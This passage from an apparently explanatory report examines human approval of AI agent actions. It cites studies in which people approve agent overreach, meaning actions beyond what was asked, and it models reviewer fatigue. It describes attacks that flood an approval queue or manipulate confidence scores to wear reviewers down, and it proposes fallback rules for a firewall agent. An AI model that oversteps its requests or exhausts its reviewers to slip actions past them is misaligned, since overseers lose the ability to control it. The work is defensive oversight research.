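People also approve actions they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an AI agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved the excessive ones 40.3% of the time. Trained analysts might do better, but they face far more than 18 decisions.

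Frequent approval requests can lead people to stop checking what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software workers' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than trust in the agent.

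Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of $C$ requests and then becomes less reliable. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number $\ell$ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, referring every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while referring only 64% of actions, chosen by risk score, let 42% through. Both rates are high because the test actions were deliberately difficult. The result follows from the assumed formula, not from observations of people, but it shows that more requests for approval can make a system less safe.

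An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by flooding the queue with harmless requests. If the system refers 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests add 44 reviews. A malicious action sent next becomes the 45th review, and the simulated reviewer has a 40% chance of approving it. If the system refers only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays reliable until the attacker has sent about 100 requests. Referring fewer routine actions therefore delays the attack, but a persistent attacker can still exhaust the reviewer.

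In the telecom system, an attacker who lowered the confidence scores in many genuine proposals would send them all to the analysts. The government guidance says that designers or operators, not the agents, should decide when human approval is needed. Berroubache's team follows this by setting the threshold itself, but the proposing agent still supplies the confidence score that the policy compares with that threshold.

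The operator could limit how many cases each agent can add to the main queue and group cases about the same device. Cases over the limit should go to a separate queue instead of being discarded, since one of them may be the real intrusion. A sudden increase in low-confidence proposals should also trigger an alarm.

Summarizing an action's consequences in the approval request may also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared such summaries with logs containing the same evidence. Reviewers who saw a summary approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, although the study was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. For a containment action, the summary could include the impact that the reviewer agent has calculated, the customers affected and the time needed to undo the action.

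### When messages stop

An agent also needs rules for when it receives no messages. The government guidance recommends that agents keep working with reduced functions when part of the system fails, and that they stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. These recommendations can conflict during an intrusion. If B stops whenever it receives no messages from A, an attacker can disable the firewall's automatic response by blocking those messages. If B instead isolates every server it has no messages about, the attacker can shut down the company's operations the same way.

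A safer rule lets B continue with a few limited actions based on its own evidence. For server 7, it might look like this:

| What B can see itself | What B does while A is silent |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Keeps existing blocks, adds no new ones and alerts the operator |
| A suspicious connection from server 7 | Blocks that connection for a short time |
| Server 7 attacking other machines | Isolates it temporarily, unless it is on the sensitive list |

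B should keep these rules and the list of sensitive equipment on its own machine, because it may be unable to reach the reviewer. The operator also has to decide what happens if a temporary block expires while B is still out of contact. Lifting the block automatically would help an attacker who keeps stopping the messages, while keeping it indefinitely could turn a false alarm into a long outage. For an ordinary laptop, the block can reasonably stay until a person checks the machine. A server that customers depend on may need someone on call who can reach it by another route.

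The fallback rules should never allow B to do more than it could while receiving messages. Otherwise, an attacker who wanted B to take a drastic action could cut the connection instead of forging an order.
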